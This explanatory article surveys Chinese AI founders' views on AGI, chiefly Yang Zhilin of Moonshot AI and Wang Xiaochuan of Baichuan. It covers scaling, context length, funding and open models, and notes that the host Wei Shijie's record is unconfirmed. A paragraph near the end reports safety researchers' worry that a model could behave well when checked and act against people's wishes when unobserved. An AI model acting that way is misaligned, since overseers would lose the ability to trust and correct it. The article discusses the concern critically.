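# Wei Shijie's interviews with Chinese AI founders about AGI

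## Wei Shijie's career, her programme and her own views on AI

Wei Shijie (卫诗婕) is a Chinese journalist who is said to have worked at GeekPark (极客公园), a technology publication, and to now host 商业漫谈Jane's talk, a business podcast and video series. Long interviews are one way founders of Chinese AI companies explain what they are building and whether they expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

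That outline of her career is provisional, because no known byline, programme description or interview with her confirms it or gives dates for her time at GeekPark or the first episode of Jane's talk. The show's platforms, its usual episode length, how she chooses guests, the share of episodes about AI and any sponsors are also unconfirmed.

Facts about other hosts can easily be mistaken for the missing details about Wei. Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), a financial journalist, hosts 商业访谈录, a show with a similar Chinese title that also covers AI and technology companies. StationLM's podcast directory entry, *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, lists 153 episodes, describes conversations of two to seven hours, and credits Zhang with 13 journalism awards. These details do not apply to Wei. Talk to JANE, a podcast on Audible, is not Wei's either. Its episodes from 2022 and 2023 include a conversation about succession in a family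 business and another with a man who had left China's foreign ministry.

### GeekPark's coverage of the large-model founders

GeekPark followed the new AI companies from early on. Tech Buzz China's *WANG Xiaochuan (王小川)* (2026), a profile of the founder of the AI company Baichuan, lists three GeekPark articles featuring him. The first came out in July 2023, about 100 days after he started the company. In June 2024 GeekPark ran a discussion among four founders, including Wang and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, on AGI, scaling and the price war between their companies. It published a long interview with Wang in August 2025.

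The list gives no bylines, so it is evidence of the outlet's interests but not of Wei's work. No GeekPark article on a large-model company has turned up under her name yet, so it is unclear how hard she pressed such companies on their AGI ambitions in her writing.

### Podcasts and sponsors

Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙) is a Chinese podcast app that launched in 2020. Its parent company ran Jike, a social network where a group for podcast listeners had been growing since 2018. According to enrichpodwave's *小宇宙*, the team noticed the group and spent a month or two in 2019 interviewing podcast makers and listeners. One complaint was that people struggled to find new shows.

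The same newsletter describes a platform that has since become more commercial, with more podcasts made for brands and new themed projects almost every week. The interview that prompted the article was part of a Mercedes-Benz campaign, though its subject was the app's own chief executive. The newsletter gives no revenue figures, and its remark that Xiaoyuzhou must have earned well that year is a guess. Sponsorship matters for any programme that interviews founders, because a host whose show takes money from a guest's company or one of its investors has a reason to go easy on the guest. Listeners can allow for that only if the host tells them. There is no evidence on whether Jane's talk has taken such money.

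### Her own views

Wei has no known stated position on AGI, AI hype or the future of work, so any change in her views can't be traced either. Her questions to guests would be weak evidence of what she thinks, because interviewers often put forward views they don't hold, knowing that a guest who disagrees will usually explain why.

### AGI, large models and scaling

A large model (大模型) is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A language model is first trained on a large amount of text. It predicts the next piece of a passage, and a program measures how far the prediction was from the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can write, translate and answer questions. Developers then usually train it further, for example on people's judgements of which answers are better. OpenAI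 used that method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The Chinese term is loose and also covers models that handle images or sound.

These systems are commercially unusual because one model can do many jobs. A company representative at the Shanghai Forum compared the product to Coca-Cola, which is also the same everywhere but needs physical distribution. The representative's company offers every customer the same model for both office and creative work, in more than 200 languages.

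Scaling means improving a model by training it with more computing power, more data and more parameters. Its appeal is that the gains are fairly predictable. Over a wide range, the prediction error L falls roughly as a power of the computing power C:

L ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the error by about 11%. This makes scaling expensive, so a company relying on it needs investors who also believe in it.

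The formula covers only prediction error. A founder cannot use it to work out which new abilities will appear at a given level of error, or whether the curve leads to AGI. Someone can accept it fully and still think that AGI needs a different kind of algorithm.

In an interview reported in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, told Fang Sanwen, founder of the investment platform Xueqiu, that the main bottleneck in AI, whether computing power, data or algorithms, changes over time. Many people at first expected better algorithms to lead straight to AGI. Once models had grown much larger, they began to worry that the internet might not hold enough usable training data.

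"AGI" is the least settled of the three terms. The definition used here, the full range of human cognitive abilities, is common, but it doesn't specify whether a system must match an average person or an expert, or whether it must act in the world or only answer questions. Companies also write their own definitions. The speaker at the Shanghai Forum said the company had had a "very unique definition" of AGI since its first day, based on the idea of an agent, which in AI usually means a system that carries out tasks as well as replying. Two founders who both promise AGI may therefore be promising different things, and a forecast of when it will arrive means little unless the founder has defined the term.

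## What the founders say about AGI, large models and risk

No known episode page or byline shows Wei interviewing Yang Zhilin, Wang Xiaochuan or any other AI founder for GeekPark or Jane's talk. The founders' views below come from their conversations with other people.

Yang has explained his views at much greater length than Wang. He was born in 1992, studied at Tsinghua University and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. According to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, he worked at Google Brain and Meta AI and contributed to Pangu and Wudao, two of China's earliest large models. He founded Moonshot AI in March 2023. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* contains English translations of two long conversations from the following winter. He spoke for two hours with Overseas Unicorn, a publication of the Chinese investment firm Shixiang, around the end of 2023. Zhang Xiaojun,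 the host of 商业访谈录, interviewed him for Tencent News, which published the transcript on 29 February 2024.

### Yang Zhilin's route to AGI

When Zhang asked Yang what he could imagine happening within three years, Yang said he expected "some degree of AGI", with AI able to do many of the things people were doing at the time, perhaps better than they did. His prediction ran to February 2027 and has already come true by that standard, since AI agents now write a great deal of software. AGI has not arrived by the much stricter standard of matching the full range of human cognitive abilities.

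His confidence came from scaling, which he told Overseas Unicorn was the only thing that had truly worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research. He had learned at Google not to invent a new algorithm for a problem that more scale could solve, and he thought the main value of a new algorithm was to make scaling work better. His historical claim is too strong, because the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, was itself a new algorithm. But much of its advantage was that it scaled so well, which fits his view of what new algorithms are for. BERT, a language model popular in 2019, did not meet his standard because it could never write an article, however large it became.

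Yang also put a number on his plans. The best models of the time had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and he was "quite confident" of reaching 10^26 within a year. Moonshot seems to have missed that by a wide margin. Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, the small chunk of text that a language model handles at one step. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

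6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is about 3% of the target, and K2 came out more than a year and a half after he set it. The shortfall did less damage than his emphasis on computing power would suggest, and his argument about efficiency helps explain why. He said that every company moves along the same scaling law and that they compete by getting more out of each operation. One of his examples was "mixture of experts", the design that lets K2 leave most of its parameters idle at any moment.

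Moonshot stood out in its first year for its context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Its assistant Kimi could accept 200,000 Chinese characters in October 2023. Yang described the history of language models as a lengthening of context, from five words in the early system word2vec to several thousand in the transformer. He said that at a context length of a billion, "today's problems will cease to be problems". Such a model could read everything on a person's hard drive. It could also keep the full history of its conversations with a user, and so adapt to that user without further training.

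The obstacle is computation. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Going from 200,000 tokens to a billion makes the text 5,000 times longer and requires about 25 million times as many comparisons. Yang said Moonshot's long-context models already departed from the standard design, and he warned that a long window is of little use if the model loses details or cannot reason about what it has read. He later went further in China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*, an interview during the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, saying that Moonshot was exploring ways to overhaul the core architecture of large models. This is largely consistent with his rule, which allows new algorithms such as a design that needs less computation.

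Yang thought fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, might eventually disappear because a long context containing a user's instructions and history would do the same job. He was roughly right about individual users, since chatbots with a memory feature store notes about a person and add them to the context of later conversations. But developers still do a lot of further training before they release a model.

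The other half of Yang's route concerned data. He compared AI to a black box with a power cord and a data cord, and said the next generation would have to unplug the data cord. He thought developers would run short of text in 2024, and that images and video would delay the problem by a year or two. After that, models would have to produce their own training material. Yang said this was already fairly easy in mathematics and programming, but nobody had a complete solution for general problems. He suggested that by 2026 a company might use ten times as much computing power to generate data as to learn from it.

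In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, the model typically makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts therefore takes a large share of the computing power, although companies rarely publish how much. As Yang expected, the method works best in subjects where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

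He told Zhang that within two to three years, possibly sooner, a single design would handle every kind of data and AI would keep improving without human data. Developers have made a lot of progress on both, but people still choose many of the problems and design many of the checks, so AI still depends on human data. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who thinks the main bottleneck keeps changing, would probably have been more careful about naming a year.

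### Money, users and open models

Yang's belief in scaling meant that he would need a lot of money to start a company. One night in the United States, around the start of 2023, he calculated that the computing power to train a large model and serve its users would cost at least $100 million, which he would have to raise within a few months. He told few people, because he thought nobody would believe it possible. By his account, he had about a month to raise the money, because investors had not yet reacted to ChatGPT before February and April would have been too late. Zhang reported that in February 2024 Moonshot raised more than $1 billion in a round led by Alibaba, at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Moonshot, which then had 80 employees, declined to comment on the deal.

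Yang told Overseas Unicorn that AGI still needed hundreds of billions of dollars, because models had to become at least another 100 to 1,000 times larger. He put the training cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, in the tens of millions of dollars. If that cost was $50 million and rose in proportion to model size, one training run would cost $5 billion to $50 billion. His total makes sense only if it also covers other expenses, such as several generations of models, failed experiments and serving users. He did not expect investors to provide it all and wanted the business to start paying for its own research.

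This is partly why Yang refused to treat products as a distraction from AGI. He called both of them ends in themselves. Users also provide evidence of what people prefer, which a laboratory cannot easily buy. His example was Midjourney, an image generator that he thought had improved because so many people used it. He expected language models to improve the same way and said a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. The comparison is shaky because a person choosing one picture out of four gives a clear signal, while a person who stops replying to a chatbot may be satisfied or fed up. Yang conceded that for text, larger base models still brought far greater gains than more users did.

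By the same reasoning, he said that Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, was in an awkward position because its users were so dispersed that it could improve only through a better base model. Moonshot has since accepted that drawback, as people who run such models on their own machines send it no conversations to learn from. It published K2's parameters, and Fortune (2026) counts the newer Kimi K3 among the Chinese models whose makers release their technology publicly.

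In return, Moonshot gets reach, which Yang also cared about. He rejected Zhang's description of Moonshot as a would-be "Chinese OpenAI", saying that he did not want to do "China's" anything and that no AGI company could survive for long inside one protected market. Speaking to China Daily, he presented Chinese developers as competing abroad and trying to change how companies build, share and make money from AI.

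Moonshot's standing has risen a great deal since those early interviews, when Yang would say only that it should match GPT-4 "soon". After K3's release in July 2026, Anastasios Angelopoulos, a co-founder of the model-ranking company LMArena, told Fortune that it might be the biggest release of the year and that open Chinese models were now surpassing closed American ones. Fortune itself wrote only that K3 appeared to be closing in on the strongest versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

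In 2024 Yang dismissed benchmark rankings as easy to game and said companies should let users vote. LMArena ranks models by users' votes, but a company can game those rankings too, by tuning a model to please voters.

Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot, but they now also compete with it by building their own large models. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists Yang among the keynote speakers at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, along with Zhipu's founder Tang Jie and researchers from Alibaba and Tencent.

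### What Yang says about risk and jobs

Near the end of the interview, Overseas Unicorn's interviewers described the search for AGI as a gamble of several hundred billion dollars and asked Yang whether he had considered its ultimate impact on society. He called only higher productivity relatively certain. Software at the time contained the intelligence of about 1,000 programmers, he said, and future applications might contain that of a million people and improve every day. He spoke more loosely about other effects. He said that training a model on many languages together would affect culture and values. Fewer people might work for money, and people might spend more of their time in a "spiritual world", possibly a vast virtual one.

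Misuse and loss of human control do not come up in that answer, and nobody asked about them. The interviewers went on to ask whether the strongest models would take most of the market.

Yang's reply to that question makes his view of jobs harder to accept. He said the leading model would enjoy a "superstar premium" for about five years, with far more users than a slightly weaker rival, and that AGI would be as interchangeable as electricity only after 50 years. If he is right, a few companies will collect most of the income while other people's work is changing. He did not say what those who no longer work for money would live on.

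Yang came closest to discussing technical safety when Overseas Unicorn asked him about explainability, the effort to understand why a model gives the answers it does, which Anthropic had been stressing. He said the real issue was trust, and that a model that almost never made things up would not need to explain itself. He expected scaling with the right data to deal with invented answers. That is a reasonable position for someone using Kimi to search a long document, but it doesn't address why safety researchers study the inside of models. They worry that a system could answer accurately whenever people check and still act against their wishes when they can't, and accuracy on past questions is weak evidence against that.

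Yang's plans for self-improvement have the same gap. He wanted models to learn without human data because it was running out, and he expected systems at the level of a future GPT-6 to improve themselves completely and exceed the limits of human ability. People who worry about losing control of AI see this as the step that needs the most care. Human examples and judgements are one of the main ways developers steer a model, so a system that learns without them needs another source of guidance. Yang seemed to see part of this difficulty, saying in the same interview that data on human preferences was very limited but that "you can't do without it". He was talking about making better products, though, and nobody asked him how a self-improving model would keep to those preferences.

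Privacy is a more immediate problem for the product Yang described. He thought the best long-term measure of an AI product was how much personal information people would give it. He wanted users to trust the AI as a friend, and he said a company should not add features merely to extract information. He was also uneasy about assigning each user a "lifelong partner", which he thought people might not accept. Later in the conversation he predicted that advertising would be important to AGI's business model, because personal dialogue could make it much more effective. That plan conflicts with the trust he wanted. A user who confides in an assistant as a friend has reason to expect that it is not helping someone else sell things, but the more it knows about the user, the more an advertiser would pay for its influence.

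### Wang Xiaochuan and Baichuan's turn to medicine

Wang has moved further from his starting point than Yang has. A Turing Post profile describes Baichuan when it had 12 large models and a $2.8 billion valuation. Its strategy was to build "super models" and "super applications" together, without pursuing size for its own sake. Wang believed that the world had passed from an information era to an intelligence era, and that mathematics, as the ultimate truth, would guide humanity into a "symbiotic future". This hopeful picture of people and machines living together includes no date for AGI or test for recognising it, so later events can hardly prove it wrong.

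In May 2026 Wang talked to 36Kr, a Chinese business news outlet, about his decision to cut the team working on Baichuan's general models and concentrate on medicine. With that decision, Baichuan stopped competing with Moonshot to build what Yang described, a single general model that keeps growing and takes over more tasks. Wang may still believe in AGI, but his company is leaving the most expensive part of the work to others.

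Wang had recalled in November 2025 that investors in 2023 preferred AGI to medicine. This account is plausible, though it suits him, since it makes the change look like a return to an earlier interest rather than a retreat from a race that had become too expensive. Yang described the market at the time in much the same way to Overseas Unicorn. Asked whether a model company should present itself as pursuing AGI or as building a super-app, he began by saying that it depended on the investors' mindset. What either founder said about AGI while he was raising money is therefore uncertain evidence of what he believed.
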